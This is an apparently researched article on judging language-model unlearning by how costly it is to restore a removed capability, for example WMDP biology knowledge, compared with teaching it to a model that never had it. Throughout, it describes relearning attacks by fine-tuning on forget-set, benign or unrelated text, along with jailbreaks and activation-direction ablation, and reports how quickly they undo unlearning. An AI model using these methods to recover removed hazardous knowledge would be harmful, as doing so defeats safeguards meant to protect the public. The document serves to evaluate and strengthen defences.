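# Measuring unlearning by the cost of recovery: how restoring a removed capability compares with learning it from scratch

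## Removed capabilities and the attacks that restore them

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability or body of knowledge but keeps the rest. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody has an index that links a given fact to particular weights, so developers can't delete the fact as they would a database entry. Instead, they train the model further in a way that damages one part of its knowledge. Someone with a copy of the weights can often restore the capability with a little more training. One way to judge an unlearning method is to measure how much training that recovery takes and compare it with how much it takes to teach the same capability to a model that never had it.

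### Two aims under one name

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere let people demand that a company erase their data, but erasing a record from a database achieves little while a model trained on that record still carries traces of it. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field since 2015, defines the goal by comparison with a model retrained from scratch on the full training set minus the records in question. Unlearning succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from that retrained model. Retraining meets this standard by definition, but few developers could afford to do it for every request, so researchers look for cheaper methods.

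Safety researchers instead want a model that cannot help with, say, building a biological weapon, and that ability does not come from any single record. Virology appears in textbooks, journal articles, lecture notes and forum threads, so removing any one text would barely weaken the model's ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this changes the role of the data. In privacy work, the records to forget and the records to keep together make up the training set. In capability work, the *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep, and neither has to match an actual part of the training data. The method has to generalise from these examples to a whole domain.

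*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test bed of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons (WMDP is short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The forget set for biology consisted of research papers on the same topics, without the questions themselves. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, because passages closer to the unwanted topic tended to teach the model that topic again.

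Removing a capability also has a different standard of success. The method must keep the model's performance high on what it should retain, and keep its performance on what it should forget low even after an adversary has tried to draw the capability out. Most methods fail to keep it low under such attacks.

### Four ways to take a capability out

Training normally lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts a text. *Gradient difference* raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set by minimising −L(forget) + L(retain). Without the retain term, the method is plain gradient ascent, which ruins the model's performance on the forget topic and tends to ruin other abilities too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes ascent-based unlearning as often superficial.

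*Entropy maximisation* has a gentler target. It trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability on forget examples, so that its predictions look like total ignorance. It trains as usual on retain examples.

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU) targets a model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer computes from a text, rather than its outputs. At selected layers, RMU pushes the activations for text from the forget set toward a random direction, while keeping those for retain text close to the original model's. Later layers then receive noise when the text is about the topic being unlearned.

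*Data filtering* removes the unwanted material before training begins. It isn't strictly unlearning, because the model never learns the material, but researchers use it as the baseline that unlearning has to match. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on text filtered to remove dual-use biology. They flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist. In the strictest version they dropped all flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, so that a useful article can stay in the training data without its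 few medical phrases.

Filtering requires a new pretraining run and a way to label an enormous corpus, and labeling errors leave in some dangerous text and remove some harmless text. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that a user pastes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

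### The relearning attack

A relearning attack trains an unlearned model further to try to restore the removed capability. In the simplest version, the attacker fine-tunes the model on the forget set or similar text. How fast this works depends on the training settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Lee and colleagues therefore run the attack at several learning rates and judge the defence by the most successful attack.

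An attacker may not need the forbidden text to restore a capability. The attack in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) used only harmless, public material related to a handful of WMDP questions. After the attack, a model that had undergone gradient ascent gave answers that a judging language model graded 6.2 on average, up from 1.27. Even unrelated text can defeat some defences. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations on harmful text, failed quickly when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Their filtered models showed no such effect, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

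These attacks all require the ability to change the model's weights. A company that serves its model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines, and even if it lets customers fine-tune the model, it can run the unlearning step again afterwards. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a safeguard for this arrangement. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot monitor the copies, recall them, or repeat the unlearning on them. The same would be true of stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often far fewer.

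### What a low score leaves open

Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions, and early results on such tests looked excellent. Li and colleagues tested CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers activations toward those of a self-described novice, whereas RMU steers them in a random direction. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, CUT reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points.

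Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the answer off a model's activations, and these did barely better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts had succeeded against the original version of a larger model in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, the model still produced gibberish at step 2,500 of the same search, although this test covered just one question per subject. They took the probe results to mean that the method did more than hide the knowledge superficially.

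This family of methods seems to leave knowledge in the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues blocked certain directions in an unlearned model's activations without changing its weights. Accuracy on the biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Nobody had taught the model any virology in between, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights.

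A near-chance score is thus compatible with two quite different conditions. Under *suppression* the capability no longer shows but remains in the weights. Under *removal* the weights no longer help the model regain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the second notion exact with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model in that world and then unlearned the fact. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Write θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer. Removal then means

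I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells about another. Someone who inspected the unlearned weights, by whatever means, would be no better placed to guess the year. The definition only makes sense for facts that one cannot work out from general knowledge, and nobody can compute the quantity directly for a large model. A test score is a poor substitute for it, because the score reflects what the model tends to output under the prompts that the tester happened to try. Probes have a similar blind spot. They can pick up information that is present in the activations and miss what sits unused in the weights.

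Testing a model only with prompts can miss knowledge that fine-tuning restores almost completely. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient-ascent unlearning reduced the score of Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, from 78.90 to 0.00. Paraphrased questions and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) each raised the score to only 0.03, while fine-tuning raised it to 78.21.

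The score of 78.21 does not settle whether the knowledge was removed either, because fine-tuning on the forget set teaches knowledge as well as uncovering it. A model that had lost everything would presumably reach the same score with enough training. But it should need more training than a model that still has the knowledge in its weights, where a short stretch of fine-tuning only has to make that knowledge accessible again. Measuring how much training recovery takes could therefore help distinguish the two cases.

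### A cost needs something to stand against

Deeb and Roger regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main weakness of relearning time as a measure. If an unlearned model recovers in 50 steps of fine-tuning, nobody can tell from the step count alone whether the information was hidden or absent. They also worry that some defences are designed to slow fine-tuning itself, and could make recovery take longer without removing the knowledge. A baseline addresses the first problem but not the second.

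The natural baseline is a *never-exposed model*, trained like the original but without the forget data. It is also called the oracle, the retrained model or the retain model, and it comes from privacy research, where a model is retrained after a deletion request. Lee and colleagues built a clean example. Their original model, with 100 million parameters, was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Their never-exposed model had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. Because it had already learned a good deal about how text works in general, the training it would need to learn Korean measures what it takes to add that one missing capability.

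Researchers already use models retrained without the forgotten content as a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on harmless text that lacks this content should leave a retrained model ignorant of it, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats the retrained model as the upper limit on resistance to relearning. When an attacker fine-tunes on the forget set, models unlearned with its method, DareU, regain the forgotten material more slowly than models unlearned with three older methods, but DareU still falls short of retraining.

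In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) worked with models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and used biology as the subject to remove. They then fine-tuned each model until its loss on biology text matched that of a model trained on the full dataset. This took 50 steps for the model treated with RMU and 350 for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The RMU model needed only about a seventh as many steps, so it presumably still held most of the knowledge. The comparison is a little rough because articles on other subjects still contain some biology, so the filtered model was not completely unexposed to it. The strict filter also removed neighbouring sciences that might have helped the model catch up, but this does not matter much here, since a model filtered only for biology articles took 325 steps.

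Steps are an awkward currency, however, since one step may process a thousand tokens or a million, and a token costs more to process in a large model than in a small one. A more portable unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × parameters × tokens.

For each training token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about twice as many operations to work out how to adjust the weights. Training therefore takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which comes to 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model. Their longest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the attacker updates every weight. The original training took about 1,800 times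 as much compute as the attack, but this ratio is a poor measure of unlearning because the original training also taught the model English grammar, geography and everything else it knows. The recovery ratio instead divides the compute needed to restore a removed capability by the compute needed to teach that capability to a model that never had it.

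## How the cost ratio is defined

The recovery ratio depends on a recovery target, the score or loss at which the removed capability counts as restored. Write τ for this target. Then

recovery ratio at τ = recovery cost at τ / baseline cost at τ.

The recovery cost is the lowest cost at which a known attack brings the unlearned model to τ. This measured value is an upper bound on the true recovery cost, because someone may later find a less costly attack. The baseline cost is the cost of bringing a model that never learned the capability to τ. A ratio of 0.1 means that the recovery cost is a tenth of the baseline cost.

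Both costs must be in the same unit. If the two models have the same size and train with the same settings on the same mixture of text, then steps, tokens and FLOP all give the same ratio, because the conversion factors cancel. Otherwise the ratios can differ. For example, an attacker who updates only a small fraction of the weights uses less compute per token than the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens implies.

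The definition should include the target score because the ratio can change with it, and a single reported ratio describes only one target. If an unlearning method hid the basic facts of virology but erased the finer details, an attacker could restore a modest score almost immediately but would have to teach the model the details from scratch to reach a high one. The ratio would be tiny at the modest target and much closer to 1 at the high one.

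### What to put in the denominator

Papers differ most in their choice of baseline. The most direct choice is the cost for a model pretrained without the forget data to reach the target under the same fine-tuning. A ratio of 1 then means that the unlearned weights no longer give an attacker a head start. The drawback is that pretraining this second model is expensive.

A simpler baseline is the number of tokens on the subject that the original model was trained on. This requires only a count, and the ratio then shows how much of the original training on the subject an attacker has to repeat. However, the count can overstate how many tokens are needed to learn the subject from scratch. The original model processed many of those tokens before it had learned much language, and the developer may have kept training it on biology long after extra text stopped making much difference. A model that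 already handles language well can presumably learn the subject from fewer tokens, so the ratio can stay below 1 even for a model that has no remaining knowledge to recover.

The largest possible denominator is the cost of the whole training run. A ratio with this denominator shows how much an attacker saves by downloading someone else's model instead of training one. That matters for attackers' budgets but is a poor measure of how well the unlearning worked.

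### One experiment, three ratios

The fine-tuning experiment by Shilov and colleagues provides enough data to calculate all three. Their method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), prepares for the removal during pretraining. Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the biology experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing.

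When the model trains on text labelled as biology, the algorithm keeps only the weight updates for the reserved part. When it trains on text confidently identified as not biology (a tenth of the remaining text in this experiment), the algorithm switches the reserved part off so that the model learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole model. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of biology. The method makes training slightly less efficient, but it tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject tends to update the reserved weights as well.

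The training data contained 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% were biology. Besides SGTM and RMU, Shilov and colleagues tested weak filtering, which removed only the biology articles, and strict filtering, which also removed articles on neighbouring sciences. The attack updated all 254 million parameters on half biology and half other text until the model matched the biology loss of a model trained on all the data.

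The RMU model reached the target after 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model took 92 million each. The ratios for RMU follow by arithmetic:

- Against strict filtering, 13 million / 92 million ≈ 0.14.
- Against the biology in the original training data, 3.7% of 3.7 billion is about 137 million tokens, and 13 million / 137 million ≈ 0.095.
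- Against the whole run, the attacker also pays for the other half of the mixture, so the bill is 26 million tokens, and 26 million / 3.7 billion ≈ 0.007.

In compute, the RMU attack cost about 6 × 254 million × 26 million, or 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, against roughly 5.6 × 10¹⁸ for the original run. The same arithmetic for the other models gives this table:

| Model | Biology tokens to reach the target | Ratio to strict filtering | Ratio to biology tokens in training | Ratio to the whole run |
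|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.007 |
| Weak filtering | 85 million | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.046 |
| Strict filtering | 92 million | 1 | 0.67 | 0.050 |
| SGTM | 92 million | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.050 |

The row for strict filtering shows roughly the highest values that any method could be expected to reach here. This model saw almost no biology, so it has next to nothing to recover, yet it scores only 0.67 against the original biology tokens and 0.05 against the whole run. Recovery that takes 5% of training compute is therefore not a sign of failed unlearning, because a model that never learned the subject gets the same score. RMU's 0.007 looks bad only in comparison with this model's 0.05, which is about seven times as high.

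Shilov and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 3.7 billion tokens, but their training settings (9,689 steps, with 512 texts of 1,024 tokens in each) come to 5.08 billion, and they do not explain the difference. The model may have gone through some of the text twice, or the larger figure may include filler added to short articles. If the size of the run is 5.08 billion tokens, RMU's ratio falls to about 0.07 against the biology tokens and 0.005 against total compute. These lower figures probably reflect compute better, since the model had to process all 5.08 billion positions whether the extra ones were repeated text or filler. The ratio to strict filtering stays at 0.14 because it compares two fine-tuning runs and does not depend on the size of the original one.

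The step counts behind that figure are 50, 325 and 350, all multiples of 25. If Shilov and colleagues checked the loss only every 25 steps, the RMU model may have reached the target at any point between steps 26 and 50, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.15. In that case, weak filtering and SGTM differ by only one check, so SGTM's ratio of 1.08 against weak filtering means little. Shilov and colleagues also ran RMU with only one group of settings, 250 steps on batches of four texts, so the result describes that run and may not be the best RMU can do.

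A high ratio can also come from general damage to the model. SGTM ended with a slightly higher loss on general text than the filtered models, and a generally worse model might relearn anything more slowly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's (8,500 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one). SGTM reached the target in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, so general damage does not seem to account for its resistance.

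### From relearn time to the Anamnesis Index

The idea of timing recovery comes from work on image classifiers. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to scrub a network's weights of what it had learned from chosen training images. One of their checks was relearn time, which is how much further training a scrubbed network needs to relearn the forgotten images. Quick relearning suggests that some of the information remained in the weights.

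How quick is too quick depends on the network and the images. Some classes of image are easy to learn, and a network that has never seen one may pick it up in a few passes over the data. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, dealt with this by dividing one relearn time by another. They called the result the Anamnesis Index, after the Greek word for recollection:

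AIN = r(M_u, M_orig, α) / r(M_s, M_orig, α).

Here M_orig is the original model, M_u is the unlearned model, and M_s is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten classes. The function r counts the mini-batches, or small groups of examples processed in one training step, that a model needs to come within α per cent of the original model's accuracy on those classes. The index is the unlearned model's count divided by the count for the model trained from scratch.

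A value near 1 is ideal, because the unlearned model then relearns at about the same pace as one that never saw the data. A value far below 1 means the unlearned model recovers much too fast and still holds information about the forgotten classes. This can happen when a method changes only the last few layers, which spoils the answers but is easy to reverse. The index can also rise above 1, meaning the unlearned model is harder to teach than a fresh one. This is a problem for privacy, because unusual resistance to one class could reveal to an observer what the developer deleted. But a developer trying to keep virology out of an open-weight model would probably want that resistance.

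The accuracy margin, α, is needed because a retrained model may take very long to match the original's accuracy exactly, or may never quite do so, and the count would then depend on small fluctuations at the end of training. But the choice of α affects the index. In an invented example, the unlearned model needs 4 mini-batches to come within ten per cent of the original accuracy and 50 to come within two per cent, while the retrained model needs 40 and 100. The index is then 0.1 with the ten per cent margin and 0.5 with the two per cent margin.

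Retraining a small image classifier without one class takes little compute, so the denominator was easy to get. With a large language model, getting the denominator is the hard part, which may be one reason many later papers report how fast an unlearned model recovers without computing a ratio.

### Relearning convergence delay

A newer measure keeps the whole course of relearning instead of the moment when the model crosses a line. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, criticise earlier studies for timing recovery in seconds, which reveals little about how the learning proceeds or how to slow it down. They define the relearning convergence delay as

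RCD = ∫ [Φ(t) − Φ*] dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

Φ(t) is the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning, and Φ* is the error it would settle at if relearning continued indefinitely. On a graph of error against steps, the delay is the area between the falling curve and Φ*. In practice, the delay is the sum of the excess error, Φ(t) − Φ*, over a finite number of steps, K. If the excess at successive steps is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the delay is 1.0. If it is 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the delay is 2.0, although the excess starts at the same value and takes only one more step to reach zero.

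Tran and Woo also prove an upper bound. For a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl) and plain gradient descent with a suitable step size,

RCD ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (L − L*).

L is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, and L* is the lowest loss available. The fraction λ₁/λ_d is the condition number, the curvature of the loss surface in its steepest direction divided by the curvature in its gentlest. When it is large, the surface is a long, narrow valley, and gradient descent moves slowly along the floor. The bound suggests that raising the forget loss or the condition number would slow an attacker down. The proposed unlearning method tries to do both by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with weight decay and random noise in the weights, while training normally on the retain set.

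The loss of a real neural network isn't convex, so the bound can guide design but guarantees nothing about an actual model. Even where the bound holds, raising this upper limit doesn't necessarily increase the delay. Tran and Woo want the delay to be as large as possible, whereas the Anamnesis Index has a natural stopping point at 1. Deeb and Roger's worry about defences that only slow fine-tuning therefore applies to the delay. Tran and Woo's formula doesn't divide by the delay of a never-exposed model, which would at least show how much resistance is normal.

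### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

The recovery ratio and the Anamnesis Index fix a target and measure the cost of reaching it. Many papers instead fix a budget, such as 100 steps of fine-tuning, and report the model's score at the end. The two approaches can rank unlearning methods differently.

Suppose two unlearned models, A and B, are fine-tuned on biology questions, and both start at 25% accuracy, the level of blind guessing. A reaches 50% within 50 steps, then improves slowly and reaches 60% only at step 400. B stays at 25% for the first 100 steps, overtakes A at around step 150, and reaches 60% at step 200. If robustness is judged by accuracy after 50 steps, B is more robust, at 25% against A's 50%, though after 500 steps the two might well tie. If it is judged by the number of steps needed to reach 60%, A is more robust, because it takes 400 steps to B's 200. If a never-exposed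 model needed 500 steps to reach 60%, A's recovery ratio would be 0.8 and B's 0.4.

Both rankings are valid, because B would hold off an attacker who gives up early, while a patient attacker would need more effort to break A. The shapes may differ because A kept some easily uncovered facts and lost the rest, while B kept nearly everything behind a defence that takes a while to break.

The SGTM results show a mild version of this. For the first 150 steps of the attack, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than the strictly filtered model, but both reached the target at step 350. A test that stopped after 100 steps would have rated SGTM as more resistant to the attack, while the fixed-target measure rates the two equally. In the repeat with matched general ability, SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues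 take this fast start, which a single number at the end of the curve would not show, as a sign that their method had removed some of the biology only superficially.

Fixed budgets are popular because the experimenter knows in advance what resources the test will need, and every model gets a score. When the target is fixed instead, some attacks never reach it, and the experimenter can report only that recovery needs more resources than they were willing to use. But a budget has to suit the models. If it is so small that no model recovers the capability, or so large that every model does, the test can't separate good unlearning methods from bad ones.

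The score after the attack also means little without a reference point. A common remedy is to subtract the score before the attack, which gives the gain from relearning, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that these gains are hard to compare when models start from different scores. If one model rises from 25% to 55% and another from 45% to 60%, the second gains half as much but ends with a higher score. The paper therefore saves a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, attacks each one, and compares only those that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. Lee and colleagues instead place the score of their distillation method, UNDO, on a scale with ordinary unlearning at one end and data filtering at the other.

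### Relearning scores that grade the metric

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, have a formula that looks very much like a recovery ratio and serves a different purpose. OpenUnlearning is a software framework for testing unlearning methods, together with the metrics that people use to judge them. A metric in this sense is any score for how much a model knows about the forget set, such as the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Dorna and colleagues take the score of a model before relearning on the forget data, mᵃ, and after it, mᵇ. They do this for an unlearned model and for a retain model, which never saw the data, and compute

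r = (mᵃ_retain − mᵇ_retain) / (mᵃ_unlearned − mᵇ_unlearned), R = min(r, 1).

Both differences are normally negative because relearning raises the score, and the signs cancel. If the retain model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, R is 0.5. If the unlearned model gains no more than the retain model, R is 1. As with the recovery ratio, a low value means that the unlearned model recovers suspiciously well. But this formula compares gains rather than costs, so the never-exposed model is in the numerator instead of the denominator.

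Dorna and colleagues used relearning to grade the metrics that measure unlearning. They started from about 400 models, all made from a small Llama model by eight unlearning methods, with invented facts about fictitious authors as the material to forget. For each metric, they kept only the models that were still useful and that counted as unlearned by that metric. If such a model then relearns the facts much faster than a model that never knew them, the metric's result was wrong. ROUGE, which counts words shared with the correct answer, got a relearning score of 0.48. Extraction strength, which reflects how much of a text the model can complete from its opening, got 0.68. The 0.48 doesn't mean that recovery takes half as much training as learning from scratch. A high score also doesn't make a metric good by itself, since, as Dorna and colleagues note, a metric that always returned the same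 number would be perfectly robust but useless. The probability that a model gives to a paraphrased answer scored 0.98 on relearning, but it was the worst of the twelve metrics at distinguishing models that knew the facts from models that didn't.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, extend this examination to models that take images as well as text. They too grade each metric on whether it detects knowledge known to be present, and on whether its results survive relearning and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits, which can bring suppressed knowledge back). Of thirteen metrics, BLEU, another measure of word overlap, had the best combined score. The KS-Test, a statistical comparison with a model never exposed to the knowledge, was best at detection but did less well on robustness. How well a metric detects knowledge is evidently a poor guide to whether its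 results will hold after an attack.

### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object to measuring a model only before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much harder to tamper with than one that fails at step 50, although both may look the same at step 500. Their tamper resistance integral adds up the model's behaviour along the way:

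TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T.

Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The researchers attack each model by fine-tuning it for 500 steps, and evaluate it every 100. They multiply safety by capability at each moment so that a model can't get a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they presumably divide the total by the length of the attack.

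This exposes defences that work by breaking the model. A version of Llama 3 with a defence called Tamper-Resistant Safeguards averaged 0.917 on safety during the attack but only 0.144 on capability, and came last of the eleven models. The safety score implies that the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when blind guessing would get 25%, most likely because it had stopped producing usable answers.

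The integral contains no baseline, though, which is a serious gap in a measure of removal. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with none of the tamper defences under test, scored highest at 0.358, and an ordinary Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters came second. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's synthetic training data may have acted as a kind of filter. They may be right, but a model can also score well because it is decent at general questions and was never much good at biology. Telling these cases apart would require running a never-exposed model of the same kind through the same 500 steps.

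## Measuring what recovery costs

The numerator of the recovery ratio comes from an attack that researchers run on their own model, so it depends on how hard they try. They fix a recovery target, choose text to train on, test a range of training settings, and record the lowest cost at which any run reached the target. If A is the set of attacks they tried, and C(a, τ) is what attack a spends to reach the target τ, the measured recovery cost is

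C_A(τ) = min C(a, τ), taken over the attacks a in A.

The measured recovery cost is an upper bound on the true cost, because A, the set of attacks tried, leaves out most of the possible attacks. Later work can therefore lower a published recovery cost, but should raise it only if the original measurement was wrong.

### Where to set the target

The target score has to be higher than a model can get without the removed knowledge. The WMDP biology questions offer four options, so blind guessing gets 25% right, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46%. A model could therefore reach a target of 45% by learning to pick the longest option, without learning any virology. To prevent this, they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version of 1,076 questions in which the model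 rates each answer separately. One attack, which altered activations directly, raised their filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on this second version. The researchers suspect that the attack only made the models better at multiple-choice tests.

Whether researchers can report a recovery cost at all can depend on the form of the test. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* describes a model unlearned with RMU that, after fine-tuning, easily regained its score on multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences. The recovery cost can therefore be measured with the multiple-choice test, but for sentence completion the researchers can report only how long they tried.

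A higher target costs more, and the last stretch can be disproportionately expensive. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* has a simplified model of why. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. In a linear approximation, T steps of relearning undo a share

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change that unlearning made along a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant. Undoing 90% of the change takes about 2.3/(cσ²) steps, and undoing 99% takes 4.6/(cσ²), twice as many. A direction with a tenth of the variance needs ten times as many steps for the same share. The paper calls this share a "recovery ratio", although it describes how much of a change the attack has reversed and doesn't compare two costs. Real networks aren't linear, so the formula is a guide to the shape of the curve and can't supply the cost for an actual model.

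### Attack data without the answers

If an attacker trains on the forget set, which contains the answers, a rising score may only mean that the attacker has taught the model those answers again. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* avoids this by keeping the answers out of the attack data. In one experiment, a small model unlearned 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. The attackers then fine-tuned it on some of that material, leaving out anything that mentioned a particular book by each author. Asked about one author's famous books, the model again supplied the missing title, *Le Petit Sultan*. When the unlearning had been light, the attack recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Longer fine-tuning did not always help. Beyond 40 steps, the success rate fell for every version of the unlearned model, so a researcher who tests only at the end of a run can miss an earlier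 success.

A second experiment shows how strongly the cost depends on what the model originally learned. The researchers trained a model to memorise lists of English names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared next to each other, and then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. For the attack they used the same lists, cut off after "Anthony". The table gives the share of test prompts for which the attacked model produced "Anthony Mark" again:

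| Steps of relearning | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

With a target of 40%, the pair that appeared seven times recovers by step 12 and the pair that appeared five times by step 17. With a target of 90%, both take 17 steps at this resolution, and the rarer pairs have no measured recovery cost.

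The choice of text matters just as much. In the same setting, relearning succeeded every time with the English lists cut off after "Anthony", 20% of the time with lists of English women's names, and 9% of the time with gibberish. Without relearning, the success rate was 0%. Someone who had tried only gibberish would have concluded that the unlearning was nearly secure. Relearning on harmless text can therefore show that knowledge remains in the weights, but a recovery cost measured only with such text may be far too high, because an attacker with more closely related text could recover the knowledge more easily.

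### Testing on facts the attacker never sees

Deeb and Roger devised a general test of whether a model has lost facts or is only withholding them. They collect facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups of 157. The developer trains the model to unlearn all five groups. The attacker then fine-tunes it on four of them, 628 facts in total, and tests it on the fifth. Training on the four groups can undo a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, but it can't teach the answers in the fifth. If the model answers those correctly, it must have kept them in its weights.

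The test works only if the facts are independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years and ran the attack on a model that had never been trained on them. Its accuracy on the held-out birth years never rose above 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

They also checked that the attack could find hidden knowledge when it was certainly there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the layers that held the knowledge unchanged. Accuracy dropped to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the birthdays it was meant to keep. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

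Their main experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on all the wrong answers to each question. They limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on material to keep fell by no more than 5%. They then computed

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same attack.

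For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. A high recovery rate is a bad result for the developer, unlike a high recovery ratio, which is a good one. The rate also counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model recovers to 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained only 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

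The result was very different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%, which may be little more than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, so the finding is tentative, but it affects much of the field because tests built on invented authors also depend on facts added by fine-tuning. A method that does well on such a test may do much worse on knowledge absorbed during a long pretraining run, which is the kind safety researchers want to remove.

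Held-out facts show whether knowledge survived, but they don't work well with a cost ratio. If the facts are independent, a never-exposed model will not reach a high score on them however long it trains on the other groups. The baseline cost is then infinite, and the ratio is zero for any unlearned model that does reach that score. A useful ratio requires a target that a never-exposed model can reach, which means attack data that teaches the subject. It is therefore best to run the two tests side by side. The held-out test also can't assess a skill such as programming, because practicing one half of a skill improves the other half.

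### Searching for the cheapest run

A fine-tuning attack can fail because its learning rate is too low to change the weights much, or so high that it ruins the model before recovering anything. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, made six passes over the data with each, tested the model after every pass, and kept the best result. They ran an even wider search of this kind against RepNoise, a defence meant to resist fine-tuning, and eventually raised accuracy to the level that fine-tuning achieved on the undefended model.

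Keeping the best of many scores biases the result slightly upward. With two test groups of 157 questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so some of the 36 scores will be too high by chance. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

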